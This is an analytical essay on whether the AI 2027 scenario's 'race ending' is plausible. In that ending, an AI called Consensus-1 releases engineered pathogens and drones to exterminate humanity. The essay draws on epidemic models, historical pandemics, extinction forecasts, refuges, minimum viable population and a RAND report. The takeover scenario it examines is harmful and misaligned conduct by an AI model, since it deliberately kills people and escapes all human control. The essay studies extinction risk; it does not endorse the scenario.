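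Experiments in real laboratories were more reassuring. In a randomized trial from the nonprofit Active Site, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) asked 153 novices to attempt five biology tasks. Some had help from an AI model released in mid-2025, and the others could use the internet but no AI. Transformer reports that only 5–7% of either group completed the three core tasks, and that the AI made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource. At those rates, only about eight to eleven people succeeded in the whole trial, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI.

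People with more training may gain more from AI. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting from the nonprofit SecureBio. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed by the publication Transformer were more worried about skilled attackers than about novices.

All of this evidence concerns people who might misuse AI, not an AI that controls industry. A human attacker needs a laboratory, practical skill and a model that will cooperate, and must also want to kill large numbers of strangers, which very few people do. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history killed five people, in 2001.

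Consensus-1 has none of these limitations. It already aims to get rid of people, its robots can do the laboratory work, and no company can make it refuse. The novices' failures are therefore very weak evidence against the race ending, and the survey is equally weak evidence for it because the researchers were judging dangers up to 2030 in a world where humans still run the factories.

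## Whether a pandemic alone could kill everyone

A disease that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people alive, roughly the population of Germany. One that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left in the tournament it ran on such risks. A disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of the world's eight billion people to leave only 5,000.

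The last 1% of humanity are harder to kill than the first 99%. An epidemic spreads through ordinary contact, so the people it misses tend to be unusually isolated or resistant, though some are just lucky. In the race ending, drones kill the survivors, but the summary page's version is true only if disease alone can kill everyone.

### How many people an epidemic misses

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is with its basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody tries to stop the spread. An outbreak should grow if R0 is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. In *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) warn that R0 doesn't measure how severe a disease is or how quickly it spreads.

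Even a very contagious disease misses some people, because it runs short of new people to infect. The textbook final-size relation gives the share who escape:

s = exp(−R0(1 − s))

Here s is the share of the population that never catches the disease, and exp is the exponential function. *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine* derives the relation from one person's risk over a whole epidemic. By the end, a share 1 − s of the population has caught the disease. Each of those people exposed R0 others on average, including people who had already had it, so the average person was exposed R0(1 − s) times. If exposures happen at random, the chance of never being exposed is exp(−R0(1 − s)), which is the right-hand side of the relation.

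Since s appears on both sides, the relation is easiest to solve by guessing and checking. At R0 = 3, a guess of 0.06 gives exp(−3 × 0.94), or about 0.06, so roughly 6% of people escape infection.

| R0 | Share who never catch the disease | Number out of eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 6% | 480 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | 56 million |
| 10 | 0.005% | 360,000 |

The share falls so quickly because, when R0 is high, most people meet several infectious people, any of whom would have been enough to infect them, so avoiding one makes little difference. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* (Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023) calls this overdetermination.

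Whether a pandemic would reach the last fraction of a percent of people also depends heavily on the disease's R0, which nobody knows precisely. Delamater and colleagues mention a 2017 review that found feasible R0 values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3, because R0 depends on how people live as well as on the disease. Textbooks usually give 12 to 18. In a world of eight billion people with no immunity, the relation predicts that a disease with an R0 of 3.7 would leave about 220 million people uninfected, and that one with an R0 of 18 would leave about 120 people uninfected. Taking the second figure literally would be unwise.

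### Why the real number is larger

The relation assumes even mixing, meaning everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A researcher in Antarctica would be as likely to meet a bus driver in Lagos as the driver's own passengers are. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* points out that this approximation may suit a small community but fits a whole country less well, "let alone the entire global population".

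Isolation matters most when R0 is high. Suppose one person in 10,000 has no contact with anyone outside an uninfected group, such as on an island, in a bunker or aboard a submarine. That is 800,000 people, more than twice the number the relation predicts would escape by luck at R0 = 10. A higher R0 would reduce the number who escape by luck but not the number who are isolated.

People also differ in how easily they catch a disease. *Detecting and quantifying heterogeneity in susceptibility using contact tracing data* explains that greater variation in susceptibility makes the final epidemic smaller. For illustration, suppose that at R0 = 10, 1% of people face a tenth of the usual risk. They would average about one effective exposure, and exp(−1), or 37%, of them would escape infection. That is about 29 million people, some 80 times the 360,000 in the table.

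Another assumption is that nobody reacts to the epidemic. But people who hear about an epidemic avoid crowds, and the simulations in *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics* suggest that more of them usually escape infection as a result. The race ending is a rare case where the assumption is reasonable, because nobody knows about the infection until the deaths begin.

Finally, some infected people normally survive. A disease with an R0 of 10 that killed 99% of the people it infected would leave about 80 million people who had caught it and recovered, and 360,000 who had never caught it. So for almost any known kind of disease, the number of people left depends more on how many recover than on how many escape infection. For the race ending's pathogens to leave no infected survivors, the chemical spray would have to work on everyone infected.

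### The worst epidemics on record

Diseases have killed a large share of humanity several times, though none has come close to killing everyone. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) puts the toll of the 1918 influenza at 1–5% of the world's population, with estimates ranging from 17.4 million to 100 million deaths. The Black Death killed more than a quarter of Europeans, and the sixth-century plague of Justinian may have killed over 10% of the people then alive, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). COVID-19 was much less deadly. *For the Good of the Globe* cites a World Health Organization figure of around 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which is about 0.2% of humanity.

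The indigenous peoples of the Americas suffered far worse after Europeans arrived. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list losses for individual peoples, including 86% of the Massachusett, 95% of the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98% of the Western Abenaki. Abenaki communities still exist. If the whole world lost 98% of its people, 160 million would remain.

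These are the best examples of what disease can do to a population without immunity, but war and the loss of land also killed people and made it harder for communities to recover. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds that elsewhere, too, the worst epidemics struck populations that famine had already weakened. The American experience would also be difficult to repeat today. One team in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament pointed out that in a connected world, no large population remains unexposed to everyone else's diseases, so a comparable death toll would require a new human pathogen.

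*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* also counts 17 events in recorded history that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. Eight were famines, five were wars and four were epidemics. Since 1500 such events have occurred about twice a century. Events that killed 10% were about a tenth as frequent, or about one every 500 years, which fits a rule that multiplying the death rate by ten divides the frequency by ten.

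That rule must break down at some death toll above 10% of people, though we can't tell where from the historical record. If it held all the way to extinction, an event that killed everyone would happen every 5,000 years, but our species has survived for roughly 300,000.

One analysis that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites uses the survival of the genus *Homo* to put the yearly chance of extinction from hazards unrelated to human activity below 1 in 870,000. That survival is better evidence about asteroids than about infections in a world with air travel, because early humans lived in small, scattered groups between which a pandemic would have had trouble spreading.

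### Animals that disease has wiped out

Disease occasionally drives other species extinct. *Wildlife Mortality Investigation and Disease Research* describes a 2006 count by the ecologists Smith, Sax and Lafferty, who found infectious disease linked to 25 of 724 extinctions of plants and animals, or 3.5%. They also found it listed as a contributing factor for 223 of 2,852 critically endangered species. Even these figures include species that had other problems, and few of the cases had conclusive evidence that disease contributed at all.

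Theory explains why such cases are rare. In the simplest models, a parasite that needs its host disappears before the host does, because infected animals become too scarce to sustain it. Francisco de Castro and Benjamin Bolker reviewed the exceptions in 2005 and found that field researchers often attributed them to a population that was already small. This doesn't apply to humans, who number eight billion and live on every continent.

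Two native rat species of Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, are among the best mammal examples of extinction attributed to disease. They died out about a century ago, and *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island* linked their disappearance to an introduced disease. They lived only on this island of 135 square kilometres, so the disease did not have to cross the ocean again to reach the last of them.

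Most of the other well-documented cases are amphibians, and even there the evidence is patchy. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* looked at 421 species thought to be threatened by a fungal disease and found confirmed illness from the fungus in only 15%. But weak evidence can also hide real cases. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, conclude that researchers may have underestimated the role of disease in past extinctions. A more recent review, *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, adds that the effects of disease are easy to miss when it combines with other pressures.

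ÓhÉigeartaigh reaches a similar view about people. He knows of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction, but he thinks disease could contribute to it alongside other causes.

### A dozen designed pathogens

The death rates in these records, including the 98% loss among the Western Abenaki, don't set an upper limit on what a designed disease could do, because nobody designed the recorded diseases to kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest that evolution may work in humanity's favour, because natural diseases often face a trade-off between how deadly they are and how easily they spread. They know of no existing disease that combines the worst known extremes of both, but think biotechnology might eventually allow one.

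There is also no historical case of anyone releasing a dozen pathogens around the world at once. The epidemics in the Americas come closest, since several diseases sometimes arrived together, but they spread by accident among people without modern medicine.

Suppose two diseases each have an R0 of 3 and would each leave about 6% of people uninfected. If escaping one doesn't change a person's chance of escaping the other, about 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.36%, of people would escape both, which is some 28 million people. With twelve such diseases, the expected number of people who escape them all would be far below one.

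This calculation fails for isolated people, who are the most likely to survive, because their chances of escaping each disease are not independent. The crew of a submarine that stays at sea avoids all twelve diseases for the same reason. Extra pathogens would kill more of the people who would otherwise have survived by luck, but not those who were out of contact. The race ending is consistent with this, because its survivors are sailors and preppers in bunkers.

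ÓhÉigeartaigh also describes a "stealth" scenario by Gopal and colleagues, in which a disease infects most of humanity before anyone falls ill, much as in AI 2027. They present it as a route to the collapse of civilization, but extinction would require something more.

### Estimates and how people made them

Published estimates of the chance that an engineered pandemic will end humanity differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's article covers most of that range because it uses several methods. The highest figure, a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, was the median answer in an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes. The median for a natural pandemic was 0.05%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that these answers were probably subjective and unreliable.

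They also estimated the risk from research on dangerous pathogens. A report by Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in an American laboratory would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would threaten humanity's existence. This gives a risk of about 0.00016% to 0.008% over a century.

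Another calculation extrapolates from past attacks with biological and chemical weapons, in which attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. On that pattern, the chance that a given attack kills more than five billion people is (5 × 10⁹)^−0.5, or about 0.0014%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that there would be one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks this large would eventually lead to extinction, which makes the risk about 0.014% a century. A version based on wars gives a risk about a third as large.

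Both calculations rely on a guess for the step that matters for the race ending, from a terrible pandemic to the end of humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the one in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", and they have no data for the one in ten either. The models may help to estimate how often terrible pandemics happen, but they provide no evidence about how often one would kill everybody. The second model also extends a trend from small attacks to five billion deaths, which is risky for the same reason that the rule about historical catastrophes breaks down.

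The philosopher Toby Ord gave a much higher figure in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century. This is his personal judgment after reviewing the evidence. It also includes outcomes short of extinction, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is more useful because it asked two groups about both catastrophe and extinction. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialized in biological risk. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Williams gives these medians for the period to 2100:

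| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The two groups roughly agree about catastrophe. The experts' median probability for a catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen is less than four times the superforecasters', but their median for extinction is 100 times as high. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of how likely such a catastrophe would be to end in extinction, about one in 80 for the superforecasters and one in three for the experts. The estimate is rough because a ratio of medians need not match what any individual believed. So most of their disagreement is about whether a disease that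 had already killed hundreds of millions of people would go on to kill nearly everyone.

The organizers collected these forecasts in a survey without asking for explanations, because they worried that written arguments about extinction from pathogens could be dangerous. On most other questions, forecasters debated in teams and wrote down their arguments. After the tournament, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens was about a tenth of what it had been before, while the experts' estimate had risen slightly.

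The 1% estimate also comes from just the seven biorisk experts who completed the final survey. Williams cautions that they may not represent the field, because the institute recruited partly through organizations that work on existential risk. The superforecasters have better records, but those records cover questions that resolve within a few years.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander used the questions about natural plagues to check whether the forecasters were competent. He used past centuries to calculate a base rate of about 20% for a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100, but the risk should be lower now because medicine has improved. The superforecasters gave 3.63% and the biorisk experts 8.14%. Alexander thought both groups had handled this easy question well. Their answers are some reason to trust them on questions with centuries of data,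 but there are no such data on human extinction.

The experts' median forecast was that neither states nor other groups would cause any biological attack with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, yet they gave a 1% chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100. The dates differ, so the answers do not strictly conflict. Williams suggests that the experts may have failed to connect their answers, or that they were considering scenarios the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose, as in AI 2027.

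ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, which is more recent than any of these estimates, gives no probability because, he writes, robust likelihoods are not possible. He thinks the most plausible extinction scenarios involve one or more pathogens "in combination with other factors".

### Thorstad's criticism

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that common calculations greatly exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. He says the people who make them assume that today's efforts will lower risk in all future centuries, and leave out both the other dangers humanity will face and how the population may change.

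Preventing an engineered pandemic preserves more of humanity's expected future when other dangers are smaller. As an invented example, suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century from all causes. If it survives this century, it can expect to survive four more (0.8/0.2). If the risk were only 0.1% a century, it could expect to survive 999 more. Preventing the pandemic would therefore save about 250 times as many expected centuries in the safer world. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's case for spending on biosecurity counts the lives of future generations, so it is sensitive to the assumed level of risk.

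Defenders can answer that nobody knows how dangerous future centuries will be. If the risk has a one in ten chance of falling to 0.1% per century, and otherwise stays at 20%, the expected future is still about 100 centuries long. Thorstad would need to show that such a fall is very unlikely, or accept that preventing extinction remains extremely valuable.

This argument concerns the value of reducing risk, so someone could accept all of Thorstad's corrections and still think that the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen is 1%. His broader doubts about the tendency to quantify, covered in the Bio(un)ethical podcast interview *David Thorstad*, bear more directly on the estimates. He might worry, for example, about the guesses inside Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models, because a precise-looking result can depend entirely on an assumption.

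Millett and Snyder-Beattie reply to this kind of doubt that "uncertainty is not cause for reassurance". If an estimate is tiny, even a small chance that it is far too low can raise the average a lot. For example, someone who is 99% sure that the risk is 0.01%, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is really 10%, should put it at about 0.11%, or eleven times higher. The reasoning is correct, but it applies equally to any imaginable remote danger, so there must be some independent reason to take the 10% seriously. For disease alone, the historical record provides very little reason to do so.

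None of these forecasts assumes an attacker like Consensus-1. They combine the chance that somebody attempts such an attack with the chance that it succeeds, and they are low partly because very few people want to kill everyone, whereas in the race ending the attempt is certain. The superforecasters' one in 80 is a fairer comparison than their 0.01%, but it also covers catastrophes caused by accidents or by attackers who never intended extinction. It is reasonable to expect Consensus-1 to have a higher chance of success, though its pathogens would still have to infect people who have no contact with others.

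## Isolated and sheltered survivors

If a pandemic killed everyone it could reach, humanity's survival would depend on submarine crews, Antarctic researchers, forest peoples who avoid outsiders and anyone else it missed. They would first have to survive the months after the deaths without supplies, and avoid catching the disease when they came out. Over the following generations, they would need to have enough healthy children to replace themselves. Rebuilding industry would take far longer, but humanity could survive without it.

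### Who would be out of reach

These groups differ greatly in size and in how long they could last alone. The figures are rough, and some are more than ten years old.

| Group | People | How long they could last without outside supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, New Zealand and Iceland | 31 million | Australia and New Zealand export food but import most of their fuel |
| Peoples who avoid outside contact | Unknown, probably thousands | Indefinitely |
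| Antarctic stations in winter | About 1,000 | Until the next summer |
| Nuclear submarines at sea | 1,000 to 11,000 | About three months |
| Bunkers and private shelters | Hardly any on an ordinary day | From 4.5 months to five years |
| Space stations | About ten | A few months |

Navies keep the movements of submarines secret, so the number of crew at sea is a guess. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) counts 130 to 150 nuclear submarines worldwide and supposes that 35 to 70 are at sea at any time. With crews of 100 to 155, that makes about 3,500 to 11,000 people. Elsewhere, the article assumes only ten submarines and 1,000 people.

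A nuclear submarine makes its own power, oxygen and fresh water, but its food runs out after about three months. Turchin and Green calculate that if an American Ohio-class submarine replaced its 24 missiles with the same weight of supplies, 1,416 tons, a crew of 155 could last five years on 5 kilograms per person per day. They think five years is also about the longest a submarine could go without an overhaul in port.

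Bunkers could shelter far more people than submarines, but they are nearly always empty. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) cites a claim that Switzerland has shelter space for its whole population, with 4.5 months of food in the communal bunkers. One American company was building three shelters for 1,000 people each, with a year of food, and another advertised shelters that could support people for up to five years.

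Newer shelter plans also depend on people having time to get inside. In June 2025 the head of Germany's civil protection agency said he wanted shelter space for a million people in tunnels, underground stations, car parks and public basements, in case of a Russian attack. The preppers who survive in AI 2027 get no warning, so they must already have been underground, either because they lived there or for some other reason.

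About 1,000 people spend the winter in Antarctica. Some are completely cut off, including the staff of the American station at the South Pole, which normally has no flights from February until about the end of October. The race ending places the attack in mid-2030, the middle of the southern winter, so these people might well escape. That timing is accidental, because the scenario's writers did not think much about the date. The winter staff would have food until the next summer, but would then have to find their own way off a continent where they cannot farm.

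The International Space Station and China's Tiangong usually hold about ten people between them. Turchin and Green cite a 2013 figure that the International Space Station can support six people for three months. The crews could return in their docked capsules, but they would land without a recovery team and be too few to matter unless they found other survivors.

Peoples who avoid outsiders are the only group that does not depend on supplies from the rest of the world. The advocacy organization Survival International estimated in 2014 that there were over 100 such peoples, and in 2025 it counted 196, most of them in the Amazon. Many have a few hundred members or fewer. They are usually called "uncontacted", but most have met outsiders at some point. They would have little resistance to a disease that reached them. Beckstead still thinks a pandemic would be very unlikely to infect all of them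 unless somebody made a special effort.

### What happened when people closed their borders

In November 1918 the trading ship *Talune* brought influenza from Auckland to Western Samoa, which New Zealand had occupied during the war. According to NZHistory's *Influenza hits Samoa*, the acting port officer did not know about the epidemic in Auckland and let passengers ashore, including six who were seriously ill. About 8,500 people died, a fifth of the population.

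American Samoa, less than 50 kilometres away, had no deaths from the pandemic. *Paradise Locked* (McLane, 2013) attributes the difference mainly to how the two territories were governed. The US Navy had absolute power over American Samoa's 8,000 people, there were few traders to oppose a quarantine, and the traditional chiefs supported it. Residents also watched the coast, because people from Western Samoa were crossing by canoe to escape the epidemic. But under the same kind of government, measles got through a rigid quarantine in 1911 and killed 24 of every 1,000 people on the main island.

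Quarantine delayed influenza but did not keep it out permanently. *Pacific islands which escaped the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic* (Shanks and Brundage, 2012) reports that influenza reached American Samoa, one of those islands, in 1926. It made at least a quarter of the population ill, but only about one person in 1,000 died. Shanks and Brundage suspect that this was a different, milder virus.

More isolated islands did much worse. An epidemic on Jaluit, in the Marshall Islands, killed 8.6% of the population in 1931. Niue lost about 4% in 1944, after airfield construction ended its isolation. Shanks and Brundage suggest that people who have encountered few respiratory infections may respond badly to a new one. The records are poor, and some of these deaths may have had other causes. Still, isolated survivors could face the same problem if they later met people carrying ordinary diseases.

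During the COVID-19 pandemic, many more islands closed their borders. In June 2020, WHO's *Defending the Pacific* (2020) listed 16 Pacific countries and territories without a case. Two years later, Policy Forum (2022) reported that only Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands had none. Fewer than 2,000 people live in the two combined.

Most of these islands eventually had to let people in. Tonga had its first outbreak after accepting international aid following a volcanic eruption and tsunami (Rising and Perry, 2022, *Long COVID-free, isolated Pacific islands hit with outbreaks*). In Kiribati, 36 passengers on the first international flight in ten months tested positive. All the passengers went into quarantine, but cases appeared in the community within days (The Diplomat, 2022). The Marshall Islands closed its borders in March 2020 and had its first community outbreak in August 2022 (Fortune, 2022).

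COVID-19 also reached Antarctica. In December 2020, 36 people tested positive at Chile's General Bernardo O'Higgins base, the first known cases on the continent. The base was far from any city but still needed supplies, which a Chilean navy ship had recently delivered. Some of the ship's crew tested positive too.

The delays were valuable partly because scientists elsewhere were developing vaccines. *COVID-19 in the US-affiliated Pacific Islands* describes how the islands used the time to expand testing and vaccinate much of their population. Survivors of a near-extinction could not expect a vaccine from abroad, but they also would not have to worry about flights, supply ships or foreign aid bringing the disease, because hardly anyone would be left to send them.

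All of these quarantines depended on a warning. Governments knew about influenza in 1918 and COVID-19 in 2020 because people elsewhere were already ill. In the race ending, no government has a reason to close its borders in time, so the infection would probably reach even New Zealand. Most of the people who escaped would be those already isolated for some other reason. A submarine crew would be safe if it sailed before the infection reached its port, but might carry the infection aboard if it left later.

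### The argument about refuges

Researchers have debated since the 2000s whether anyone should build refuges to preserve the species. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007) that the answer depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive a disaster. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, a disaster slightly worse than one that kills most people will kill everyone, and a refuge would be useless. If people differ a lot, a disaster might leave a population close to the minimum needed to avoid extinction, and saving 100 more people could decide whether humanity continues.

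Hanson models the second possibility with a simple formula:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

Here T is the population before the disaster, D is the number of deaths, and S is the disaster's strength, measured as the number of people it would kill if the population were unlimited. When S is small compared with T, D is almost equal to S. As S grows, D gets closer to T but never reaches it. With a population of eight billion, a disaster would leave only 100 survivors if S were about 80 million times T.

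Hanson fitted both models to the historical pattern of war deaths and got very different results. If everyone is equally vulnerable, the chance of a disaster that kills everybody is about one in 1,000 per year. With his formula, it is less than one in three million. He calls the analysis "very crude", and nobody has data on disasters of this size. But his formula seems much more realistic for disease, since some people are much more isolated than others.

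Hanson imagined secret, well-stocked rooms deep in a mine, and suggested filling them with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because a group of 100 could not run modern machines and would have to start again with much simpler ways of living. The philosopher Karim Jebari, in *Existential Risks* (2015), borrowed the idea of safety barriers from engineering. A ship's watertight compartments can keep it afloat whatever causes the hole, and he hoped that permanently occupied underground refuges would likewise protect humanity against disasters nobody had foreseen. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) also considers refuges in space, where the high cost could be shared with scientific or commercial missions.

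Beckstead is sceptical of refuges, arguing that most disasters would either kill the people inside them too or leave many survivors outside. Even if only one person in 10,000 survived a pandemic, he argues, the survivors would include many farmers and hunters, and a refuge for 100 people would add almost nothing to the total. Its main advantage would be that its occupants were organized and had their supplies in one place. He can think of only two disasters that might leave people in a refuge as the sole survivors, an engineered pandemic and a type of nuclear weapon designed to spread radiation, and he doubts that either would.

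Turchin and Green think Beckstead underestimates both dangers, because new technology could make them much more likely. They propose adding women, seeds, books and tools to existing submarine crews, then converting an old submarine into a dedicated refuge at a cost of up to a billion dollars. But they put the chance that a refuge submarine would save humanity at only 1% to 10%, depending on the disaster, and admit that in most plausible catastrophes more people would survive on land.

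Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson proposed using whole countries as refuges instead of bunkers. Their 2020 paper, *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, ranked 20 island states and put Australia first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland. Any of these countries would preserve far more people and skills than a bunker. New Zealand's five million people could keep hospitals, universities and at least some industry running.

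Baum and Adams (2022), in *Pandemic Refuges*, agree about using existing places but doubt that those places need to be islands. By January 2022, Western Australia had recorded 49 COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people, compared with about 8,000 in New South Wales. China had recorded nine per 100,000, even though the pandemic began there and it has land borders with 14 countries. The Chinese figures may be too low, and the virus spread very widely after China abandoned its policy in December 2022. Still, China's almost three years of suppression showed that a government with enough control over people's movements can suppress a disease in a country that isn't an island.

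Baum and Adams therefore distinguish between closed refuges, which allow no contact with the outside, and open ones, which allow some contact and contain any outbreaks. An open refuge can trade and help people elsewhere, but it must detect infections. It would fail against the silent disease in AI 2027 for the same reason a border closure would. A closed refuge could work if its occupants were already inside, which is why Hanson and Jebari wanted people to live in theirs permanently.

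Beckstead, like Turchin and Green, thinks refuges would be little help against a hostile superintelligence, because it could go after the survivors. This reason does not depend on how far a disease can spread.

### How many people it takes

The minimum viable population is the smallest group that has a given chance of surviving for a given time. Estimates for humans range from about 100 to more than 40,000, mainly because researchers assume different time spans, dangers and levels of control over who has children.

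Much of the work concerns genetic variety. A small population loses variety by chance, because some versions of a gene do not happen to reach the next generation. If N people contribute equally to each generation, the share of the original variety that remains after t generations is about:

(1 − 1/(2N))^t

After ten generations, a group of 50 people keeps about 90% of its genetic variety, and a group of 500 keeps about 99%. Ecologists have often used a "50/500 rule", which requires 50 breeding individuals to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough variety to adapt in the long term. Turchin and Green rely on this rule, but they cite a 2014 paper in which Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook recommended doubling both numbers.

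The real population must be larger than N because some people are too young or too old to have children, and some have many more children than others. The sex ratio also matters a great deal. A population of M men and F women counts as 4MF/(M + F) breeding individuals. A submarine crew of 75 men and 75 women would count as 150. A crew of 145 men and five women would count as about 19, and five women could not have enough children for even 19 men to father large families. Turchin and Green expected only a few women in each American crew. The number has risen since they wrote, but most submariners are still men.

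Research on space travel has produced both the lowest and the highest figures. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year voyage in 2018 and found that a starting crew of 98 could be enough if the travellers followed strict rules about who could have children together. In a 2014 paper, the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended at least 14,000 people, and preferably about 40,000, for a voyage of roughly five generations, to preserve much more genetic variety and allow for a disaster on the way. What a lucky and careful group would need is closer to the smaller number than to Smith's, which is what a planner might want before risking everyone's descendants on a single ship.

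History suggests that small groups can found lasting populations. Hanson assumes a minimum of 100 people because genetic studies suggested that about 70 founders each settled the Americas and Polynesia. But the Polynesian study estimated about 70 women among the founders of New Zealand's Māori population, so the whole group was probably at least twice as large. The American figure counts only breeding individuals, so that group was also larger than 70.

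Pitcairn is a more extreme case. In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled there with about 18 Polynesians. By 1801, murder and illness had left only one man alive, along with several women and their children. By 1856 the island had nearly 200 people, more than it could support, so they moved to Norfolk Island.

An estimate of the odds should also count groups that left no descendants. Polynesians had lived on Pitcairn centuries before the mutineers arrived, but they had died out or left. Other small settlements disappeared without any written record, so we do not know how many failed for each one that succeeded.

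Inbreeding alone would probably not wipe out a small group of survivors. Turchin and Green cite research finding that the children of first cousins have 1.3 to 1.6 times the usual rate of birth defects, or 4% to 5% instead of 3%. Researchers have linked repeated marriages between relatives in Pakistan to a doubling of infant mortality. A population with high birth rates could survive this. A greater danger for a group of 100 is that one bad harvest, shipwreck or fight could kill most of the people able to have children.

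Hanson thinks humanity might need many thousands of survivors if they were scattered around the world and could not reach each other. He also assumes that only one in fifty disaster survivors would live through the social collapse that follows. At that rate, 5,000 initial survivors would shrink to 100, his minimum. This makes the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 5,000 for extinction more sensible than it might seem, although the one-in-fifty figure is speculative and would not apply to people who already live without modern society.

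### From survival to industry

A population that lasts might still be poor for thousands of years. Hanson expects 100 survivors to start with hunting and gathering, move to farming when there are enough of them, and rebuild industry only when the farming population is large and dense. He thinks they would return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years of being able to grow as fast as early farmers did.

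His estimate fits a rough calculation. Growing from 100 people to eight billion takes about 26 doublings. Early farming populations doubled about once every thousand years, and at that rate the growth would take about 26,000 years. Industry would make the last few doublings much faster.

Beckstead is less sure that recovery would happen. He discusses the economic historian Joel Mokyr's view that industrial society depended on an unusual set of cultural practices in Europe and might otherwise never have appeared. If so, the survivors' descendants might live indefinitely without rebuilding it.

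The survivors would inherit buildings, tools and books, which early humans lacked. Hanson points out that much of this would decay before a small population could use it. But stored food and seeds would help almost immediately, and a group that found a well-stocked warehouse might not have to hunt and gather in its first year.

### How much of an obstacle this is

Isolation is a very strong obstacle to extinction if people have warning. If only New Zealand kept a disease out, five million people would survive, over a hundred times the largest estimate of a minimum viable population. Isolation is a weaker obstacle against a disease that infects almost everyone before anyone notices it.

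In that case the submarine crews, Antarctic staff and peoples who avoid contact might total 10,000 or 20,000 people. This estimate is very rough, especially because nobody knows how many people live in uncontacted groups or whether remote villages elsewhere would escape. It is still above the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold, and infected people the chemical spray missed would add to it.

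Extinction would require every surviving group to fail. If there were 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of founding a lasting population, the chance that all of them failed would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 such groups, it would be 0.6%. These figures are too low if the groups' chances are linked, for example because they all encounter the same lingering disease when they leave isolation. Even so, having many separate groups reduces the risk of extinction more than making one group slightly larger.

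A pathogen alone would therefore probably not cause extinction, even if it killed everyone it infected. A submarine crew would have to find food, and probably more women, within months of coming ashore. An uncontacted people in the Amazon could keep hunting, growing crops and raising children, perhaps without ever learning that almost everyone else had died.

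## What control of industry adds to the attack

In the race ending, the people the pathogens miss have no chance to rebuild, because Consensus-1 can send drones after them and has factories to build more. In May 2025, a month after AI 2027 appeared, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the think tank RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report on what an AI would need in order to kill everybody. They found that an AI using disease would also have to reach the groups the disease missed, and keep itself running with no humans left to maintain it.

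### RAND's three threats

Vermeer described the project for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and considered only disasters that would leave no survivors.

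This approach made sense, since one convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis. It does not produce a probability, but the team did not want one. Vermeer writes that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, and that his team doubted such figures were much use to policymakers.

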